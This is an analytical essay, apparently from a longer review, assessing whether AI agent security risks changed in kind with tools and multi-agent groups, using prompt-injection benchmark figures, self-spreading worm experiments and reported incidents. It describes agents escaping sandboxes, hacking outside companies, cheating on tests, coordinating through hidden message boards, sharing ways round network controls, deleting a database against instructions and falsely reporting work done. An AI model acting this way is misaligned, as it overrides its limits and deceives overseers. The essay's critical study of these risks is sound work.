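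Listing the differences between a past case and a present one makes it harder to overlook those that matter. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May advised officials to write down how the two cases were alike and different before discussing what to do. One of their examples was a new strain of swine flu that infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in early 1976. It reminded officials of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions. The much milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had less influence on them. The government vaccinated more than 40 million Americans, but the expected epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis.

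Russell Alexander, one of the government's medical advisers, had asked what new evidence would persuade his colleagues not to go ahead with mass vaccination. They never properly answered him. Neustadt and May recommended asking "Alexander's question" of any plan that depends on a forecast, because people find it easier to name such evidence before they commit themselves.

In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson wrote that his model of growth modes predicts a change within about a century to an economy that doubles every month or faster, and that the change should take less than five years. The model also implies that human capacities grew fairly smoothly throughout the foraging era, apart from temporary disasters, which archaeologists can check now.

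Zhang and colleagues' analogy could be tested in a similar way. The idea that tools bring a new kind of security problem would be wrong if defences against planted text worked as well for an agent with a bank account as for a chatbot. The idea that groups bring their own dangers would be wrong if securing each agent separately stopped nearly every attack on a group.

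## Did security problems change in kind when models gained memory and tools?

The HAE framework places memory and thinking at its first level and tools at its second. If the step from thinking to acting was a separate revolution, it should have a rough date, and it should have exposed people to dangers that an agent that could only think did not pose.

### The dates in the HAE table

Zhang and colleagues give a year for each of the 46 entries in their table of attacks and tests. Counting the years at each level gives this result:

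| Level | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinker | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 17 | 2024 | 2023.71 |
| Doer | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 2024 | 2023.85 |
| Society | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 16 | 2024–2025 | 2024.50 |

The median year is 2024 for both the Thinker's 17 papers and the Doer's 13. For the Society's 16 papers, the median falls between the eighth, from 2024, and the ninth, from 2025. On average, the Doer's papers are only about seven weeks newer than the Thinker's, while the Society's are about eight months newer than the Doer's.

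The table contains 44 different papers, two of which appear at two levels. InjecAgent, a set of tests from 2024, appears under both the Thinker and the Doer. The 2023 paper that made indirect prompt injection widely known appears under the Thinker and the Society. Removing InjecAgent from either level doesn't change the median, but removing the 2023 paper from the Society moves that level's median to 2025.

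Researchers studied attacks on thinking and attacks on tool use at the same time. In the table, about a third of the papers at each of these levels date from 2023. Research on groups of agents seems to have come a little later.

The table cannot show when companies released these abilities, because Zhang and colleagues chose the papers and some of the years reflect publication delays. PoisonedRAG circulated in February 2024, but the table lists it under 2025, when a conference published it. Product dates are better evidence, and they fit the framework badly. OpenAI gave ChatGPT plugins for browsing the web and running code in March 2023, and began testing memory that lasted between conversations in February 2024. In the best-known product, then, tools, which the framework places at the second level, arrived almost a year before long-term memory, which it places at the first.

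### One cause, many consequences

Prompt injection works because a model reads its instructions and its data in the same stream of text. Developers can't solve this by training models to ignore every instruction in an email, because users often want an agent to follow one. If the woman from the Lisbon example says "register me the way the organiser describes", her agent has to follow the instructions in the organiser's email. The model must estimate from wording and context which instructions serve her, and training can improve that estimate but can't make it certain.

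The consequences of a wrong estimate depend on what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose an attacker has added a line to the hotel's confirmation saying that guests must now pay a deposit to a new account.

- If she pastes the email into a chatbot without tools, the chatbot may repeat the false statement, and she decides whether to believe it.
- If the agent has long-term memory, it may store the account number and use it next month.
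- If the agent can pay, the money may be gone before she reads anything.
- If it can pay only with her approval, she gets a request that she can refuse, provided she reads it.

Zhang and colleagues file injection under the Thinker even when the harm comes from an action, so their table oddly lists InjecAgent twice. The Thinker's section classes the paper as a cognitive bypass, which by their definition has no effect outside the conversation, while the Doer's section classes it as a reality breach. Both rows describe the same attack with the same cause, and they differ only in where one looks for the harm.

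### The case for a change in kind

A user can ignore a false sentence but may not be able to undo an agent's action, such as deleting a file. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a script to update a system and deletes the backups first. If the update then fails, nobody can restore the old version.

An agent also acts with valid credentials. A bank's login system checks identity, so it accepts a customer's agent even when the agent is carrying out a stranger's instruction. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on how agents interact with other systems, argues more generally that conventional security relies on rules fixed in advance and assumes that a program that has proved its identity will keep to its defined logic. An agent may become unreliable after opening a certain web page, but its permissions stay the same.

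*SoK* supports the argument with Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never leaking a password. No inspection beforehand can therefore certify every agent as safe on every input. This is weak evidence for a change in kind, because the theorem applies just as much to ordinary software. Engineers have long dealt with this limit by restricting what programs may do while they run.

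Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination, as when the bank's agent from an earlier example reads a customer's transactions and emails them to a stranger. A filter that checks one operation at a time misses this. Models are not good at noticing such combinations either. In a 2024 test that Zhang and colleagues describe, GPT-4 often failed to see the danger in downloading medical records and then forwarding them to an address it had not verified.

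### The case for a change of degree

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) focuses on the software around the model rather than the model itself. Many developers control which tools an agent can use but do not check whether each use is allowed. If a customer-service agent has a refund tool that accepts any amount and destination the model supplies, the model's output determines how much the company pays and to whom, even though the model reads emails from strangers. The paper treats this as a confused deputy problem, which is much older than language models.

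On this view, the features that seemed new are familiar. Bank clerks have valid credentials and can make transfers that nobody can reverse, and embezzlers steal through a series of routine-looking steps. The remedies are also familiar. For example, the program that runs the Lisbon agent could refuse payments above 700 euros and payments to anyone other than an airline or a hotel. A planted email might still fool the model, but the thief would gain little.

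Those who see only a change of degree are right about the cause of injection, which stayed the same when models gained tools. But a chatbot's mistakes could affect the world only through a person who had read them, while an agent can act without anyone checking first, so defences have to do more. A filter that stops 99 out of 100 planted messages is good enough when a successful attack only adds unwanted text to a chatbot's reply. It isn't good enough for an agent with access to a bank account if an attacker can send a thousand messages. Spending limits, approvals and backups, which would make little sense for a program that only writes, became necessary once models could act. Tools therefore created a kind of problem that was new to language models, though banks and software engineers had faced it before.

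### How often injection succeeds

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, became the standard test. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes its design. The agent works on an ordinary request in one of four simulated settings (banking, travel, an office or the messaging service Slack), and the testers plant an instruction with a different goal in the material it will read. They judge whether the attack succeeded by the agent's tool calls and the changes in the simulated setting at the end, so an agent that only talks about the attack does not count as compromised. Zhang and colleagues quote a figure of up to 47.7 per cent for the share of cases in which GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, followed the planted instructions.

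Current models resist those attacks much better. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) ran AgentDojo on recent models and added attacks with goals closer to the user's own. For the Lisbon agent, sending the woman's contacts to a stranger would be a goal far from the user's, and booking the wrong hotel would be a close one. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the first try and within three tries, counting only runs in which the agent reached the planted text.

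| Model | Distant, fixed goal | Near goal, wrong result | Near goal, harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7 / 1.5 | 3.4 / 7.5 | 1.4 / 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0 / 1.5 | 5.4 / 10.9 | 2.1 / 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 / 2.3 | 13.7 / 32.4 | 2.1 / 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2 / 5.9 | 16.4 / 32.2 | 4.2 / 8.3 |

A developer who tested only with the old attacks would conclude that the problem was almost solved and that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differed little. When the attack's goal is close to the task, GPT-5.6 Sol fails about four times as often as Opus 5 if the goal is a wrong result, and one and a half to two times as often if it is a harmful one. The models seem to have become good at recognising instructions unrelated to the task, which is easier than recognising a wrong detail within it.

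Defences show the same weakness when attackers adapt to them. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks against whatever defence is in place. Fewer than 10 per cent of the standard attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro when it had no defence. A filter called PIGuard reduced that to zero, but it also lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time with the filter in place, more often than the standard attacks had without it.

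Persistence helps attackers too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document in which Anthropic reported its tests of the model in November 2025. An automated attacker succeeded against one version of it in 4.7 per cent of coding scenarios with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

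1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.047, this gives 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred. The real figure for a hundred is much lower, so some scenarios must have been far harder to attack than others. A single average does not show this variation or how much an attacker gains by trying again.

The largest body of attacks by people comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave no hint of it in its final reply. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus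 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Those percentages depend on which attempts are counted. The 8,648 successes are 3.2 per cent of all attempts, but 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 that participants thought good enough to submit for judging. Participants could also see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that a real attacker usually lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. The organisers have repeated the competition several times since. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), attackers in the competition's scenarios try to cause irreversible harm, such as destroyed data and unintended payments.

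Other tests report far higher rates. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models against 500 attacks in each of two agent designs. Attacks succeeded 90.55 per cent of the time when the agent chose one step at a time, and 79.05 per cent when it first wrote a plan, which seems to have helped it notice steps that didn't belong. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in the step-by-step design, while *INFUSE* (2026) reports that attackers compromised GPT-5 in 26.3 per cent of runs. The rates depend on each test's attacks, tools and scoring rules as well as on the model, so they are useful for comparing agents within a test but of little use for comparing tests from different years.

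### What agents have done

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations and had got into a few. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a handful of decisions in each operation. Claude also exaggerated its successes, such as by reporting passwords that did not work. The attackers were Claude's users, so this case did not involve planted text that deceives someone else's agent. Espionage is an old danger, and the agent replaced much of the skilled labour it requires. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between then and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud.

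Agents have also destroyed data without any attacker. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to change nothing. The database held records on more than a thousand executives. The agent reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin recovered it. Whether a deletion can be undone depends on backups as well as on the agent. Mistaken reports are a separate problem, which also appeared in *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers tested agents for two weeks. In several cases, the agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not.

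The most serious incidents known so far came from tests of hacking ability. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform. They later gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Customers' data was not affected.

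The models were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another through a channel they had improvised. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed. They kept searching because they had read that the test also checked how an answer was found, but OpenAI's version did not. OpenAI found that training had rewarded such cheating in the model mainly responsible, and that the cheating had become more common as that model was trained.

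Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been told to attack a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a contractor's test environment was connected by mistake. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get out, whereas human error had given Anthropic's models internet access.

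Anthropic at first called this closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning the models from various points in the records with edited inputs. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the package, behaved much the same when the signs that it was on the real internet were clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. Anthropic now blames recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. It also disclosed a fourth incident and reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had deleted some of the records in the first.

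Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was more severe than anything it had reported before but not a new kind of misalignment. That conclusion supports a change in degree rather than in kind, although the models at fault were Anthropic's own, and METR had agreed to investigate independently. It also covers only the models' behaviour, not its consequences. Earlier models had shown similar recklessness in low-stakes settings.

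Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A volunteer maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

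### Does harm follow autonomy, permissions, capability or users?

A simple product helps to separate the possible causes. The expected harm from attacks on agents is roughly

*H* = *N* × *q* × *s* × *d*

where *N* is the number of tasks that people give to agents, *q* the share in which an agent meets an attack, *s* the chance that the attack succeeds, and *d* the average damage when it does. More users mean a larger *N*. Permissions mostly affect *d*. Autonomy affects *s*, since a person who approves each step may stop a bad one. Injection tests measure only *s*. The product is also too simple, because attackers prefer valuable targets, so *q* and *d* tend to rise together.

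*AutoDojo* has the most direct evidence on autonomy. It sorts requests by how much the user leaves to the agent. On banking tasks, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time when the user left the most to the agent, 23.2 per cent in the middle group and 13.9 per cent when the user specified everything. The model and its tools were the same throughout. But the requests also differed in how much the agent had to rely on outside text, which may explain part of the gap. An agent told to "do what this letter asks" must take instructions from the letter, while one given an exact amount and account number can ignore the letter's instructions.

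In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the group behind the HAE framework) studied whether agents do things their users have not authorised. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases. In one example, a woman asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some. They ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three sets of surrounding software, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of the runs.

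Agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1 per cent) as at low (19.3 per cent). They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than under malicious instructions (17.6 per cent), so a defence designed only to detect attackers would miss much of the problem. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that did not. This suggests that less autonomy helps, but the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often on tasks where the limits were easy to see.

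AuthorizationBench leaves the forbidden actions technically possible in every task, so it can't show what narrower permissions would achieve. The incidents are better evidence of that. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Outside experts agreed that the controls were poor. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that many in his field would find them "sloppy". In Anthropic's first review, 6 of 141,006 runs had led to a break-in, about one in 23,500. At AISI, where the internet connection was deliberate, agents misbehaved in about one run in 12. The gap is large enough to matter even though the two organisations used different tasks and counted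 different things.

Permissions are only part of the explanation, however, because AISI's models behaved differently with the same access. Mythos 5 had 9 bad runs in 43, GPT-5.6 Sol had 1 in 35, and the other five models had none in 44. These runs were not fully independent, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Models also behaved differently in Anthropic's simulations. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of them, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent.

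The newer models did less harm, so capability alone doesn't determine the result either. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and resistance to injection. *INFUSE* reports that GPT-5 was easier to compromise than the newer GPT-5.4 and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. In the privilege study, by contrast, the stronger models were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they are better at following complicated instructions, including an attacker's. Capability more clearly affects how far an agent can get once it has gone wrong. For example, a weaker model could not have found the flaws that let OpenAI's agents out.

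The worst incidents happened in laboratories, before or apart from any sale to the public, so the number of users explains little about them. It probably matters a great deal for fraud and everyday mistakes, but nobody has published a count of harmful events alongside the number of tasks agents perform.

Mitchell and colleagues make the most general claim that risk rises with autonomy, but they based it on statements about agents from surveys, products and news reports, and on reasoning about the values at stake, without measuring harm. None of these studies varies autonomy, permissions and capability independently. An experiment could do so with a few models and one fixed set of planted emails, by giving only some agents a wallet and making half of each group ask before every step. If having a wallet affected the amount of harm and asking did not, the HAE framework's ranking of agents by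 their equipment would be justified. If asking removed most of the harm, a scale based on the user's role would predict harm better.

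## Did security problems change in kind when agents began to work in groups?

Almost any failure looks worse when a hundred agents have it, so a risk should count as emergent only if nobody could have predicted it by testing each agent alone. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) defines multi-agent risks in nearly the same way, and its examples include collusion, cascading failures and information leaks.

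Suppose several agents plan the Lisbon trip together, and the workshop starts on 5 April. The agent that reads the mail writes the date European style, as 05/04. The agent that books flights reads it American style and buys a ticket for 4 May. Each agent would have passed any test of its own work. The failure comes from how their work combines, and it can happen without an attacker or a large group.

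### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as with the misread date. In conflict, their goals differ, as when two travellers' agents bid against each other for the last hotel room until both overpay. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete or check one another.

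Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, which *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises. Some are familiar from economics, such as agents knowing different things or being unable to make promises that others trust. Others concern the group as a whole, such as network effects and "emergent agency", where the group has goals or abilities that no single member has.

One of their case studies concerns German petrol stations. Economists found that after stations adopted pricing software, profit margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. Testing the software at one station would not have revealed the harm to drivers. The economists had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software, but this is still good evidence of an emergent harm outside the laboratory. The case involved no language models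 and nothing that resembles a society.

The HAE framework covers problems similar to those Hammond and colleagues describe, but groups them differently. It has no heading for conflict, although Zhang and colleagues mention agents that exhaust shared computing power. It treats infection as a main threat, whereas Hammond and colleagues include security among their risk factors.

### Many copies of one failure

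A weakness that many agents share can do as much damage as an emergent one, but it is easier to predict. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of obeying a certain planted message. On average, one agent obeys. If the agents respond independently, the number that obey will nearly always be four or fewer. If they are copies of one model that always respond alike, there is a 99 per cent chance that none obeys and a 1 per cent chance that all 100 do.

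The variance of the number of failures, a measure of how widely it swings, is

*n* · *p* · (1 − *p*) · [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

where *n* is the number of agents, *p* the chance that each fails and *ρ* the correlation between any two agents' failures. In this example, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1 if *ρ* is 0, 3.3 if *ρ* is 0.1, and 10 if *ρ* is 1. Real groups fall somewhere in between, because copies of a model may have different memories and instructions.

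Correlated mistakes matter most when agents check each other's work. If three independent reviewers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, only 0.1 per cent will get past all three. If the reviewers share a model and its blind spots, as many as 10 per cent could. A company can look for this problem without forming a group, by giving each reviewer the same cases separately and comparing their mistakes.

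### When does a bad message spread?

Contagion is different, because it depends on connections. Suppose each agent that accepts some false bank details writes to *k* others, and a share *p* of those accept the message and pass it on. Each deceived agent then deceives *kp* others on average. After *n* rounds, the expected number of newly deceived agents is

(*kp*)^*n*

If *kp* is below 1, the outbreak dies out after reaching 1/(1 − *kp*) agents on average, including the first. If *kp* is above 1, the outbreak can grow until few new agents are left to reach, though it may still die out early by chance.

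| Contacts per agent (*k*) | Share that accept (*p*) | *kp* | Newly deceived in round 10 | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.001 | Dies out after 2 agents |
| 20 | 5% | 1 | 1 | On the threshold |
| 40 | 5% | 2 | 1,024 | Grows until contacts run out |
| 40 | 2% | 0.8 | 0.1 | Dies out after 5 agents |

Writing to 40 contacts instead of 10 turns a nuisance into an epidemic, even though each agent is no more likely to follow a planted instruction. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent of planted instructions succeeded, depending on the model. At those rates, *kp* would exceed 1 if each agent wrote to more than 200 contacts for the most resistant model, or to at least 12 for the least resistant. An instruction that also had to make the agent copy it would probably succeed less often.

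The formula has no terms for roles, norms or common goals. Email assistants whose owners have never met can exceed the threshold, and the Morris worm of 1988 spread among computers without any AI. This kind of contagion also fails the strict test for emergence, because an engineer could measure *p* on a single agent, count its contacts and predict the outbreak before connecting any two agents.

When agents share a model, however, the average value of *p* is misleading. Suppose that 5 per cent of wordings deceive every copy of the model and the rest deceive none. With ten contacts per agent, a wording that works has a *p* of 1 and a *kp* of 10, so a thousand more agents accept it in the third round, even though the average *kp* of 0.5 implies that the outbreak should die out. An attacker who can test wordings on a private copy will send one that works. Defenders therefore need to know how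 *p* varies between messages as well as its average.

### Experiments on conventions

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether a group can acquire habits that its members lack. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model played a naming game. At each step, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent received a record of only its last five games, and the instructions did not mention a wider group.

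With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

More surprisingly, in a version with only two letters, groups of Llama 3.1 agents favoured M, even though copies with empty memories chose it 50.8 per cent of the time, close enough to half to be chance. Ashery and colleagues traced the groups' preference to how the model responded to failure. After failing with M and then Q, an agent went back to M 84.8 per cent of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time.

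Ashery and colleagues conclude that testing isolated agents would not easily reveal the group's bias. That is true if the agents are tested with empty memories, but the percentages describe how a single agent responds to particular histories, so a tester who tried those histories could have predicted the result. Whether a risk counts as emergent therefore depends partly on how thoroughly people test individual agents.

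They also added agents that always gave the less popular answer. The share of these agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2 per cent (about one agent in 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was 25 per cent. A single hijacked agent could therefore overturn a convention in some groups but have little effect in others.

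The experiment shows that conventions can form without a leader, but the choice between Q and M harms nobody. Each group also used only one model, and the agents met at random. Zhang and colleagues cite the study as confirmation that groups have their own social dynamics. The study supports that claim, but it provides much weaker evidence that those dynamics are dangerous.

### Worms, fraud and ordinary breakdowns

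Other experiments tested harmful attacks that spread from agent to agent. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues built Morris II, named after the 1988 Morris worm. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the attacker sends an email containing an instruction that makes an AI assistant copy the instruction into its own replies. When the assistant retrieves the email while drafting an answer, it sends the copy to the next assistant without anyone clicking on anything. In Agent Smith, from the same year, Gu and colleagues hid the attack in a subtly altered image. Placing one such image in one agent's memory started an exponential outbreak in a simulated network of about a million agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrated, on a controlled testbed, a worm that spread from a single message through a widely used type of agent.

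These experiments show that *kp* can exceed 1 in networks that researchers build, but not how often it does elsewhere. Anthropic researchers have described a different kind of worm, a small AI model that copies itself between household devices. According to AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), they think this may be only months away, but they based their estimate of its spread on one type of gadget and one past outbreak of ordinary malware.

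Ren and colleagues simulated financial fraud on social networks, in which some agents invented news and others endorsed it. The fraud was more successful when the agents collaborated more closely. This illustrates how several accounts with a shared purpose can seem to confirm one another, although people have long run the same scheme with fake reviews.

Groups of agents also fail without an attacker. Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined records of multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into three categories: poor design or instructions, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Only the second requires a group, since a lone agent can also misunderstand its task or fail to check its work. According to Zhang and colleagues, misalignment is the main trigger of cascades, in which later agents build on an early error instead of correcting it.

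A group's structure can limit the damage from a faulty agent. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which groups with a manager coped better with a faulty member than flat groups or chains did, because the manager could catch errors. But a compromised manager can mislead every agent below it.

### How much of Moltbook came from people?

Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. People could read it but were not supposed to post. The agents used OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that owners choose a model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, and can configure the agent through text files. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion, Crustafarianism, and written manifestos against humanity.

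Zhang and colleagues present Moltbook as an example of the Society's risks. They repeat a claim that millions of autonomous agents there spontaneously formed closed networks with encrypted communication and group ideologies. Evidence published the month before their survey makes this hard to believe. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that security researchers traced the site's supposed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts. A security flaw also let people post as any agent.

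Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' activity. OpenClaw agents check the site on a schedule, so Li expected agents to post at regular intervals when left alone and at irregular intervals when a person prompted them. He measured regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours give about 0.1, while gaps of 0.5, 1 and 10.5 hours give about 1.4. He classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

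Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes Li examined began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, which posted within a second of one another, produced 32 per cent of all comments.

Timing is an imperfect test because an agent that checks the site regularly but posts only when it finds something to answer will look irregular without any human help. The figure of 54.8 per cent may therefore be too high. A later shutdown offers some support for Li's method. The site reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This suggests that people were watching the irregular accounts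 closely, but it does not show that they wrote the posts.

Even when agents acted on their own, they seldom behaved like a community. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. Agents reciprocated attention in 3.3 per cent of cases, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. More than nine in ten authors never returned to a discussion they had started, and 97.3 per cent of comments received no upvotes.

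Much of this behaviour followed the site's own instructions. Every 30 minutes, agents fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server and carried it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in the checklist. The checklist was therefore a serious security weakness. An attacker who took over that one file could have given orders to every agent that fetched it, without having to spread the attack from agent to agent.

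Other researchers see more of a society among the agents. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed data from about 185,000 active agents and found patterns familiar from human forums, such as a few very popular posts and attention that fades with time. But many processes produce such patterns, including some that involve no social life. Word frequencies in a book, for example, are just as unequal. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports signs that agents selectively police risky instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues give reason to doubt that this policing worked as moderation, since posts that exposed passwords and other credentials stayed online.

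Li cites research that found attempts at prompt injection in 2.6 per cent of Moltbook's content. None of these studies documents an instruction that spread itself through the network.

### Agents that organised themselves

OpenAI's agents began to organise even though the company meant them to work alone. In July 2026 it started tens of thousands of agents on the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the collaboration from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents.

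The agents downloaded software from a shared server where they could see one another's activity. An agent with an impossible task set up a message board there by creating folders whose names served as messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the founder of the board handed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget. The successor assigned jobs to other agents, which often delegated parts of those jobs. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found 9 that had received work originating with this coordinator. The agents also used signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage shared projects.

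Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that could have spoiled their own results. This is the best field evidence so far of an emergent risk from AI agents. OpenAI traced the inclination to cheat to training and could have looked for it in single agents, so the inclination itself was not emergent. Working as a group let the agents act on it at a much larger scale.

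Shared weaknesses also contributed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies one prototype model as the main driver, though other models took part in the test. The agents also shared a false belief about the test's scoring rules, which more than a thousand agents failed to correct. They may have misread the same document in the same way, or the error may have spread through the board.

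The investigation was limited because Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and because OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

A second group of OpenAI agents, probably unconnected with the first, used a little-visited German-language wiki as a message board. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by agents working on timed web searches. The agents were supposed only to read the internet, but they found a way to post and shared answers and ways around restrictions. One agent posted a trick for evading network controls, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. The investigators had the posts but not the agents' reasoning. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reports that OpenAI acknowledged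 the coordination.

A shared problem seems to have mattered more than a social network in getting agents to cooperate. Moltbook gave agents a forum but no common task, while OpenAI's agents had common tasks and made their own forums. The models and settings also differed, so this comparison can't prove what caused the cooperation. People did not direct the work at OpenAI, but they had set impossible tasks by mistake and left the agents a way to communicate.

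### How far does the comparison with human society go?

The coordinator, the delegated jobs and the signals resemble parts of a human organisation, and the handover to a successor resembles cumulative culture. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the incident showed agents can preserve discoveries and build on one another's work. But unlike early humans, these agents did not have to develop language or organisation from scratch, because they had learned from a vast amount of human writing that describes both.

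Several things that hold human societies together were missing or weak among the agents. People sometimes make sacrifices for relatives. Agents have no families, although some with identical tasks formed teams. Some of the agents that took risks for the group believed their own runs were already spoiled, so they had little to lose. Reputation needs lasting identities and a memory of who behaved well. Moltbook had profiles and scores, but its votes did not separate good contributions from bad ones.

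Law is also different for agents, because control over them usually comes from outside the group. Their operator can stop or disconnect them, which makes them easier to contain, provided someone notices what they are doing.

The largest difference is the lack of independent minds. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so a company that expects a "society" of agents to correct its own errors, as a jury or a scientific community sometimes does, may get the same opinion from every agent.

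### Which claims have evidence from outside the laboratory?

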